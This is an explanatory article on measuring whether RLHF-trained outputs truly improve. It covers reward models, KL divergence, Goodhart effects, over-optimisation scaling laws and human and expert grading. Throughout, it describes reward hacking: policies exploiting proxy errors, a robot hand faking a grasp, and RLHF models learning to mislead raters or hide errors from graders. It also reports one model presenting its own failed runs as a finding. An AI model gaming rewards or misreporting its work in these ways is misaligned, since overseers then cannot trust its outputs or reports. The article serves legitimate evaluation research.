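# Measuring the true quality of AI outputs when preferences are the only training signal

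## Why can't the training score show whether outputs improved?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers turned to these comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference data serve as a proxy for this missing formula. Developers use the comparisons to learn a score, then train the model, called the policy, towards answers that score highly. The score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the quality that the developers actually want.

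The training score can keep rising after the answers stop improving. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers trained a policy on medical questions and rewarded it by rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. They also kept a separate score that was not used in training. Both scores rose at first. The separate score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, but the training score kept rising to 72%, with no sign of the decline.

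### From comparisons to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early and much-copied version of the procedure from OpenAI. The researchers showed people a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They released 64,832 such comparisons. The labels were noisy even though the researchers trained the labellers carefully. On a subset of the tasks, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

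The next step fits a reward model to the labels. This is usually a language model with an extra final layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The link between those numbers and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

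Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all comparisons of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss for a pair of answers is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer two points below.

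These formulas use only the differences between scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the scale has no natural zero and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. If the score for a prompt rises by two points during training, the reward model is in effect predicting that raters would choose the new answer over the old one 88% of the time, but no raters have compared the two.

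### Raising the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-n requires no training. It draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The selected answer was a sponge when n was 10, but when n was 100 it was a rambling sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward almost four times as high.

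Researchers need some way to say how far either method has moved the policy, and the usual choice is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a policy π and a starting model π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π

To compute the KL divergence, we sample answers from the new policy, take the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting model, and average the results. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. For example, if the new policy always gives an answer that the starting model gave half the time, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this log-ratio from the reward during training, partly to keep the policy from drifting towards answers unlike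 any in the reward model's training data.

For best-of-n, the formula log n − (n−1)/n estimates the KL divergence from the original model. At n = 1,000 it gives 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats. Many papers treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. It is close when the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats, which is a fair assumption for long free-form text. It can be far too high for a model with two equally likely answers, where the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats however large n becomes.

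KL divergence cannot replace a measure of quality. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation, and they note that changes to a policy can increase the divergence greatly even when they are unrelated to reward.

### Quality, approval and proxy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people often conflate when they call a model "better". True quality is what the developers want, such as a program that works. Human approval is what raters, typically individuals short of time, record in practice. The proxy reward is a cheap automatic imitation of that approval.

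Errors enter both when raters label outputs and when the reward model learns from those labels. Raters miss subtle errors and can overrate answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The reward model learns these mistakes from the labels and adds its own because it has seen a limited number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues distinguish the two sources of error and state that their experiments cover only the gap between the reward model and the labels. As an example of the gap between labels and intent, they cite a simulated robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually holding it. A reward model that matched the raters perfectly would not have prevented this.

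So asking the raters again solves only part of the problem. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF raised human approval but barely changed correctness.

### Why new prompts do not help

Over-optimisation means training against a proxy reward past the point where true quality stops rising or begins to fall. Testing the model on examples it has not seen does not detect over-optimisation, though it is the standard check for overfitting, a similar problem in which a model memorises its training examples and does poorly on new ones.

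Lambert distinguishes overfitting, where the training and test scores measure the same task on different data, from over-optimisation, where the policy does improve at the proxy but the proxy itself is wrong. Suppose a reward model gives half a point too much for every extra paragraph. The policy learns to write long answers, and it also writes them on new prompts, where the same reward model overscores them again. The score on new prompts will closely match the score on the training prompts, but this shows only that the habit of padding has generalised.

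A reward model can also score well on unseen comparisons and still be a poor guide to the current policy's answers. Those comparisons involve answers from earlier policies, and optimisation then changes the answers the policy produces. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), states formally that good predictions under the distribution of answers the reward model learned from do not guarantee good behaviour under the distribution the optimised policy produces.

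Scoring outputs with a second reward model, one not used to train the policy, does help. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against only one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This comparison catches errors peculiar to one reward model, but errors that come from the raters are likely to be in both halves of the data, and both reward models will reward them.

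### The simplest case of Goodhart's law

The general principle goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Some of this follows from arithmetic alone. Let the proxy reward be true quality plus independent noise, and let both follow normal distributions with mean zero and the same variance. Now pick out an answer whose proxy score is 4. Quality and noise have identical distributions and add up to 4, so by symmetry each contributes 2 on average. The expected true quality is 2, half of what the score promised. For unequal variances Gao and colleagues give the general result, which with zero means is

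expected true quality = proxy score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the noise had three times the variance of quality, an output that scored 4 would have an expected quality of only 1.

Best-of-n shows what happens as selection gets harsher. With a variance of 1 for both quality and noise, the averages come out as follows.

| n | KL formula (nats) | Proxy reward of selected answer | True quality of selected answer |
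|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The shortfall grows from 1.1 to 2.3, but true quality keeps rising. It always will in this model, because expected quality is a fixed fraction of the proxy score. This kind of noise makes the training score too high but never makes further optimisation harmful.

Yet when Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies increasingly hard against an early reward model, labellers at first liked the summaries more and then less, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. Well-behaved noise alone cannot explain this decline.

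One possible reason is that the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. The very highest scores then come mostly from large errors rather than high quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that under such noise, selecting for ever higher proxy reward can bring expected quality back to the starting model's level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a similar conclusion. As a rough rule, they find that with heavy-tailed error, a proxy that correlates 0.9 with the goal can become counterproductive once selection is stricter than the top 49%, and one that correlates 0.99 can do so once selection is stricter than about the top 14%.

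It is unclear whether real reward models behave like this. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous. Independent noise, heavy-tailed or not, also cannot lower average quality below its starting level, because a better answer always has at least as good a chance of being selected as a worse one.

The more likely cause is that the reward model's errors are small on ordinary answers but large on the answers the policy produces after optimisation. Gao and colleagues, who fitted curves to the rise and fall of quality in a simulated setting, attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, so the reward model learns that longer is better without limit. Optimisation then leads the policy to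 write answers so long that this is no longer true.

Training against a flawed scoring system does not always lower actual quality. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overstates the risk when it says that too much of this training eventually will. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but because the rankings are still correct, best-of-n does no damage at any n. The same paper cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which, depending on the conditions, quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Evaluators cannot tell from the proxy reward alone which of these is happening.

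### What an independent measure must be independent of

Checking whether outputs improved requires a second measure whose errors differ from the ones the policy has learned to exploit. Fresh human evaluation avoids the reward model's mistakes, but if the new raters are as hurried as the people who labeled the training data, they will repeat those people's mistakes. Developers can also use a held-out judge, usually a stronger language model, which must play no part in the training reward. Separate weights are not quite enough, because a judge that shares the reward model's bias toward long answers will also give padded answers high scores.

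Tasks with known answers, such as programming problems with unit tests, can be scored without relying on anyone's taste. But the answers have to stay out of the training data, and many of the tasks people give language models have no answer key.

In a simulated gold standard, a large reward model stands in for the human labellers, so experimenters can score as many answers as they like. The policy must never train directly on this gold model's scores. Because the gold model also supplies the labels for the proxy, its scores can reveal where the proxy fails to reproduce those labels, but not where the labels themselves are wrong. The gold model does make mistakes. The one Gao and colleagues used scored "a pothole" slightly higher than "a sponge" as the answer to the riddle.

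Live users bring their own questions, so their votes don't depend on the developers' choice of prompts and raters. Once developers train on those votes, however, the votes are no longer independent of the reward. Wen and colleagues, for example, built one of their reward models from votes on ChatbotArena, a public comparison site.

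## How do people measure whether outputs improved?

The most direct way to find out whether training improved a model's answers is to have people read them. People make mistakes, so the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the comparison.

### Comparing answers in pairs

In the usual design, an evaluator sees a prompt and two answers, one from the policy and one from a baseline, and picks the better one. The baseline can be the model before training, a competing model or a person. Evaluators should not know which answer is the policy's, because someone who expects the policy to do better may read its answers more generously. The order of the answers should also be random. If the policy's answer always came first and evaluators had a slight habit of choosing the first answer, the policy would win some comparisons because of its position. With random order, the same habit only pulls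 the policy's win rate a little towards 50%.

A choice between two answers doesn't show why someone preferred one, so researchers often collect ratings of specific qualities as well. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, had labellers rate summaries of posts from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. Accuracy meant that the post supported everything in the summary, and coverage meant that the summary included the important information. A summary with any unsupported statement, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy.

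Accuracy and coverage can conflict when people compare summaries. In one post, a woman worried about her bridesmaids and about crying while trying on wedding dresses. One summary mentioned both the dresses and the bridal party but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try dresses on. The other was accurate but covered only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers preferred the first summary and three the second.

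RLHF improved the ratings on all four scales, most of all on coverage. The trained model received the top overall mark for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for a model of the same size trained only to imitate human-written summaries, and 23% for the human-written summaries themselves.

### Training the evaluators

An earlier OpenAI project had produced summaries that its labellers rated highly but its researchers thought were fairly poor. To avoid a repeat, Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves and wrote instructions from what they learned. They then gave new labellers paid training, sometimes showing them straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept the labellers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

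Before seeing the post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could compare labellers. Most batches also repeated a comparison between the imitation-trained model's summaries and the human-written ones, to check whether the labellers' standards were drifting. The result stayed roughly constant over time.

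Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on summaries by a single model. Across the project, agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. Guessing would give 50%. Using three labellers' majority choice raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per comparison to cover more comparisons.

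The researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some disagreement therefore probably comes from details that one reader overlooked, though discussion also pushes people towards the same answer. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since evaluators who all miss the same error will still agree.

### The win rate and its margin of error

The usual summary of these comparisons is the win rate, the share in which evaluators preferred the policy's answer to the baseline's. For a win rate p from n independent comparisons,

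standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 standard errors either way. With 1,000 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points and the margin is about ±3 points. A win rate of 52% would then be compatible with no improvement at all. With 100 comparisons the margin is about ±10 points, and halving any margin takes four times as many comparisons.

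Comparing two models adds uncertainty. If each model is tested against the same baseline in a separate set of 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error on the difference between their win rates is about ±4.4 percentage points.

The formula also assumes that each comparison adds new information. If ten people judge the same 100 pairs and always agree, the margin on their 1,000 votes is still ±10 points. The formula covers only chance variation. If evaluators overrate long answers, a large enough group of them will produce a very precise but wrong number.

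### How baselines, prompts and ties change the result

A win rate depends as much on the baseline as on the policy. In tests by Stiennon and colleagues, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback beat human-written summaries 61% of the time, while an imitation-trained model ten times its size beat them 43% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these results imply that the smaller model would beat the larger one about 67% of the time, compared with its 61% against the human-written summaries.

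Some baselines are easy to beat. On a dataset of news articles, labellers gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the official reference summary. The researchers examined 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 cases the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that was not in the article. This is probably because the references were "highlights" from news sites, often for readers who had already seen the headline.

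The win rate also depends on the choice of prompts. About two-thirds of the Reddit posts in the main dataset were about relationships. A policy that won 70% of comparisons on relationship posts and 45% on everything else would have a win rate of about 62% on that mix, but 53% if the proportions were reversed. Developers also need to keep the prompts they use for choosing between versions of a model out of the final test, as Stiennon and colleagues did with 1,913 posts. Otherwise the winning version's score may be partly due to luck on those prompts.

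Ties can change the number more than either. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons the policy wins 400, ties 300 and loses 300.

| Treatment of ties | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Count as losses | 40% |
| Count as half a win | 55% |
| Leave out | 57% |
| Count as wins | 70% |

All four conventions are defensible, but readers can't tell whether the policy did better or worse than its baseline unless they know which one the evaluators used.

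### The rise and fall of summary quality

Stiennon and colleagues also used human comparisons in 2020, and found that heavy optimisation was making their summaries worse. They trained several policies against the same early reward model with different KL divergence penalties, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

The most extreme policy with published summaries had a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model. The policies behind the main results reached only 14 to 18.

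The good results were partly due to length. The trained models wrote longer summaries than people did, and within the limit of 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) labellers tended to prefer longer ones. Stiennon and colleagues used a regression to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. It fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the larger model. Length accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over its imitation-trained counterpart. It is debatable how much of this to subtract, because a longer summary can contain more of what the reader needs.

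The experiments also tested ROUGE, then the standard automatic metric for summaries, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE matched labellers' judgments about 57% of the time on summaries from imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback.

Part of this drop occurred because the comparisons were harder. Labellers agreed with each other 71% of the time on the larger imitation-trained model's summaries and only 60% on the feedback-trained model's, although the second figure has a standard error of about 6 points. The reward model's agreement with labellers also fell, from 70% to 62%, but stayed above chance. ROUGE was also worse as a training target. When the researchers used best-of-n to pick summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked earlier and at a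 much lower level than when they picked by reward model score.

### Expert graders and the Remote Labor Index

A labeller can read a Reddit post and two summaries in a few minutes. Current models also produce architectural plans, animations and research reports, which take longer and may require professional knowledge to check.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, each with the client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours. For each project, three graders independently compare the AI's work with the professional's and give one of three verdicts, with a written justification: a reasonable client would reject the AI's work, it is as good as the professional's, or it is better. The majority decides. A system's score, called its automation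 rate, is the percentage of its projects that earn either of the two favourable verdicts.

Graders know which work is the human reference, so the comparison is not blind. The researchers tried detailed rubrics but dropped them because they found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. Graders instead judge the work as a whole.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, much more often than for summaries, but this is weak evidence that graders can recognise a success. Graders passed only 2.5% of the projects done by the best system, an AI agent called Manus, and two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. When graders compared two AI systems' work directly, where the answer was harder to predict, they agreed 56.9% of the time. With three options, they would agree 33% of the time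 by chance, and they made opposite choices only 5.9% of the time.

Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Two graders passing outputs at random at that rate would agree only about half the time, so high agreement on newer models would be much stronger evidence of reliability than on older ones.

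The leaderboard in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has no confidence intervals, but the formula used for win rates can give rough ones. On 240 projects, Fable 5's margin of error is about ±4.6 points, small enough to distinguish its score from the 2.5% score of October 2025. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differ by five projects, which could easily be chance.

Some of the rise also comes from changes to the test setup that helped the models. The original tests had a budget of $30 per project. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had added a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved it or the money ran out. The scores measure the model together with its budget and the second agent, so they can't isolate the effect of training the model.

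### Replacing the graders

Mazeika and colleagues reported that each grader took an average of 11.4 minutes per project. At that rate, three graders need about 137 hours in total to grade all 240 projects for each system. The Center for AI Safety tried to avoid this manual grading with an automated judge, an AI agent that opened both pieces of work in the appropriate software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The developers set the judge's threshold so that its pass rate on four earlier systems matched the human graders' 3.3%.

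The judge did much worse on two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.25%, and it passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human graders passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it greatly overestimated how often their work was acceptable.

In one architecture project, for example, GPT-5.5 had to produce a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A grader has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to notice this, and current agents are still weak at operating such software.

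### Where hand grading and benchmark indices disagree

The research group Epoch AI grades models on tasks from its own work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data analysis and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt, with no human help and roughly the information a new employee would get.

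Unlike the Remote Labor Index, Epoch AI uses rubrics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score each model by the share of rubric items it meets, out of those a human employee would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest averages, at 65%, but Epoch AI would reject or revise every one of these pieces of work if an employee submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A mistake like this could ruin a report that meets most of its rubric items.

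In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong followed up with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so the verdict still depended on the baseline.

The November results also differed from Epoch AI's own Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on the index, but graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Benchmarks may not capture such a difference because, as Hong and colleagues point out, they are often limited to easily graded tasks, and developers sometimes train models for them. In the October round, models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that needed judgement.

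But luck can strongly affect an average over so few hand-graded tasks. If a model's scores varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over 11 tasks would have a margin of error of about ±12 points, and the difference between two such averages would have a margin of about ±17, as large as the gap itself. Giving both models the same tasks reduces that margin, because a hard task lowers both scores. Even so, the gap is better evidence that the index can miss something than that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general.

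Task selection also affects the averages. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average can stay flat while the models improve.

### Time and expertise

Outsiders can do little to check expert grading. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from regrading the work. Epoch AI labels the *Remote Labor Index* entry in its benchmark directory "Not enough info".

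The graders also spend only about 11 minutes on a project that typically took a professional more than 11 hours. This was probably enough time to catch the failures of 2025, when 36% of the AI systems' submissions were incomplete and 18% had problems such as corrupt or empty files. One common failure was a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

A wrong measurement takes longer to find in a floor plan that looks professional. Mazeika and colleagues expect graders to agree less as the work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced graders and giving them more time. Both would make each evaluation more expensive. Training may also increase the need for them, because a policy that learns from human approval can become better at making its errors hard for graders to notice.

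## What do experiments with a simulated gold standard show?

To find where quality peaks during optimisation, researchers have to measure it at many points and for many reward models, which takes far more judgements than people can supply. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues drew 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts for one best-of-n experiment. Having people label all 12.5 million answers at 30 cents each would cost $3.75 million. Generating the answers and scoring them with two reward models took about 700 GPU hours.

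An experiment of this size was possible only because the scores came from a simulated gold standard rather than from people.

### How the experiment works

Gao and colleagues introduced the design in 2022. It has five steps:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for its InstructGPT models, and froze it. Its score is the gold standard.
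2. They generated pairs of answers to the same prompts and labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one.
3. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.
4. They optimised a policy against one of the proxies, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
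5. They scored the policy's answers with the gold model at many points along the way.

The researchers then shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1. A gold score of 1 therefore means one standard deviation better than the starting policy's average answer.

For best-of-n, drawing a fresh set of answers for every value of n would waste most of them. Gao and colleagues instead used an estimator from an earlier OpenAI project, WebGPT. It takes one large sample of N answers, sorts them from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and averages over every possible subset of n. The answer in position i has the highest proxy score in a subset only if the other n − 1 answers all come from the i − 1 positions below it. This gives

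expected gold score = sum over i from n to N of [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × (gold score of answer i)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Suppose there are four answers with gold scores of 0, 1, 3 and 2, in order of rising proxy score. The estimate is 1.5 for n = 1, 2.17 for n = 2, 2.25 for n = 3 and 2 for n = 4. The estimate peaks at n = 3 because the answer with the highest proxy score does not have the highest gold score.

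### The two laws

Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

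The coefficients α and β depend on the method and on the reward model. A larger α means quality rises faster, and a larger β means the gains erode sooner. The second formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, but versions without this defect predicted the later parts of the curves less well.

Quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), and putting this back into the formula gives a score of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. At that point the bracket in the formula equals β, so the score is β times d. (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum best-of-n score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

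The table works through an example with invented coefficients.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d where the gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |
| Invented coefficients | α = 1, β = 0.2 | α = 0.6, β = 0.2 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats | 54.6 nats |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.48 |
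| KL divergence where the gain is gone | 25 nats | 403 nats |

In this example, best-of-n peaks at n ≈ 1,400. Losing the whole gain would take an n of about 200 billion, which nobody would use in practice. Reinforcement learning can optimise much further, as it did in the summarisation experiments.

Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n, but the two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores. Reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

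The researchers chose the formula for the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It also predicted the gold scores well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The evidence for the reinforcement learning law is weaker. Coefficients fitted to the early part of training predicted the later part, but the researchers had already seen the later data when they chose the formula. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores under either method.

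### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peak scores. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, so only β had to change. The peak score is sensitive to β. In the invented example, cutting β by 10% raises the peak by about a quarter.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. Gao and colleagues note that other experiments at OpenAI had found that larger models need less data to do better than chance, so the common threshold may be specific to this setup.

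The size of the policy seemed to matter less. The researchers compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. Both policies reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, even though one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the proxy's errors sooner.

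Two policy sizes are a small sample, and later evidence is mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained against the same weak judge. Early in training, a panel of other judges rejected about 39% of the rubric items that the weak judge had newly credited. This share rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes.

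But Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that larger policies could peak earlier. They trained policies to write stories, using LLM judges as the proxies and a larger judge as the gold standard. When the proxies wrote out their reasoning before choosing, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of the run, at about step 460. This doesn't directly contradict the 2022 result, because a larger policy may move further from its starting point with each step.

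Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty that Stiennon and colleagues had used. With the penalty, policies reached higher proxy scores at a given KL divergence, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, as stopping sooner would. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

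Coste and colleagues likewise found that using the penalty alone to eliminate the decline also removed much of the improvement. With a single proxy, this took a penalty weight of 0.2. They also trained five proxies from different random seeds and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a deduction for disagreement. With either rule, a penalty weight of 0.01 prevented the decline without noticeably reducing the improvement.

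Another option is to retrain the reward model on fresh labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit. If k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k, each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra rounds therefore add βd log k to the score. In the invented example, splitting the run into two rounds would raise the score at d = 7.4 from about 1.5 to 2.5. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

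### Why AlpacaFarm needed noisy labels

Unlike human labels, the labels in the 2022 experiment were perfectly consistent. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how much this difference matters. They prompted OpenAI's language models to choose between answers, trained 7-billion-parameter policies on the choices, and repeated the main experiments with crowdworkers.

The simplest simulator was a single GPT-4 prompt. It agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers about 65% of the time, nearly as often as another crowdworker did (66%). But training on its labels gave misleading results. The policies' win rates rose and then fell when people supplied the labels and judged the results, but they didn't fall when GPT-4 did both. Best-of-n with n = 1,024 also looked much better than reinforcement learning, a finding that strongly disagreed with the human results.

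GPT-4's labels were too consistent to simulate human ones. Dubois and colleagues estimated that a single label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for people and 10% of the time for GPT-4. They therefore built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from three models and various prompts, and flipped 25% of the training labels at random. With these changes, the rise and fall appeared in the simulation too.

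The random flips were mostly responsible for the decline. In a separate test with best-of-n, neither the pool nor the single GPT-4 prompt produced a decline without them. But the researchers chose the amount of noise to get this result. They tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and 25% was the lowest rate that produced over-optimisation. So the experiment shows that noisy labels can cause a decline like the one seen with people. It is weaker evidence that noise causes the decline seen with people, since their mistakes aren't random flips.

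Over-optimisation doesn't always require noisy labels, since Gao and colleagues found it without any noise. When Coste and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiment with openly available models, they had trouble seeing a decline in the gold-standard score under best-of-n, up to n = 12,500, until they flipped 25% of the labels. Noise may simply make the decline start early enough to observe.

The AlpacaFarm simulator ranked training methods much as human feedback did. Across all the models in the study, the ranking from simulated training and evaluation had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human feedback. The correlation was 0.94 when only the models the researchers had trained themselves were included.

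It was much less useful for training a policy to please people. The table shows how often crowdworkers preferred each policy's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Labels used for reinforcement learning | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 44% |
| Simulated pool with 25% of labels flipped | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |

The noisy simulator reproduced the dynamics of human feedback better than GPT-4 did, but training on it brought no improvement that people could see.

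### How much improvement can a given amount of data support?

Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for the effect of the amount of training data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. Their gold standard was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy they then tried values of n up to 8,192 on new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. This peak closely followed

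peak gain = a + b√(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants.

The argument for this formula starts with a simple selection problem. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of m answers is on average about σ√(2 log m) better than the mean. A set of M comparisons includes at most 2M different answers, and in this model the labels carry no information about any others. This limits how much anyone can gain from the labels, however they use them. A limit K on the KL divergence sets a second ceiling, of σ√(2K). Together they give

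gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

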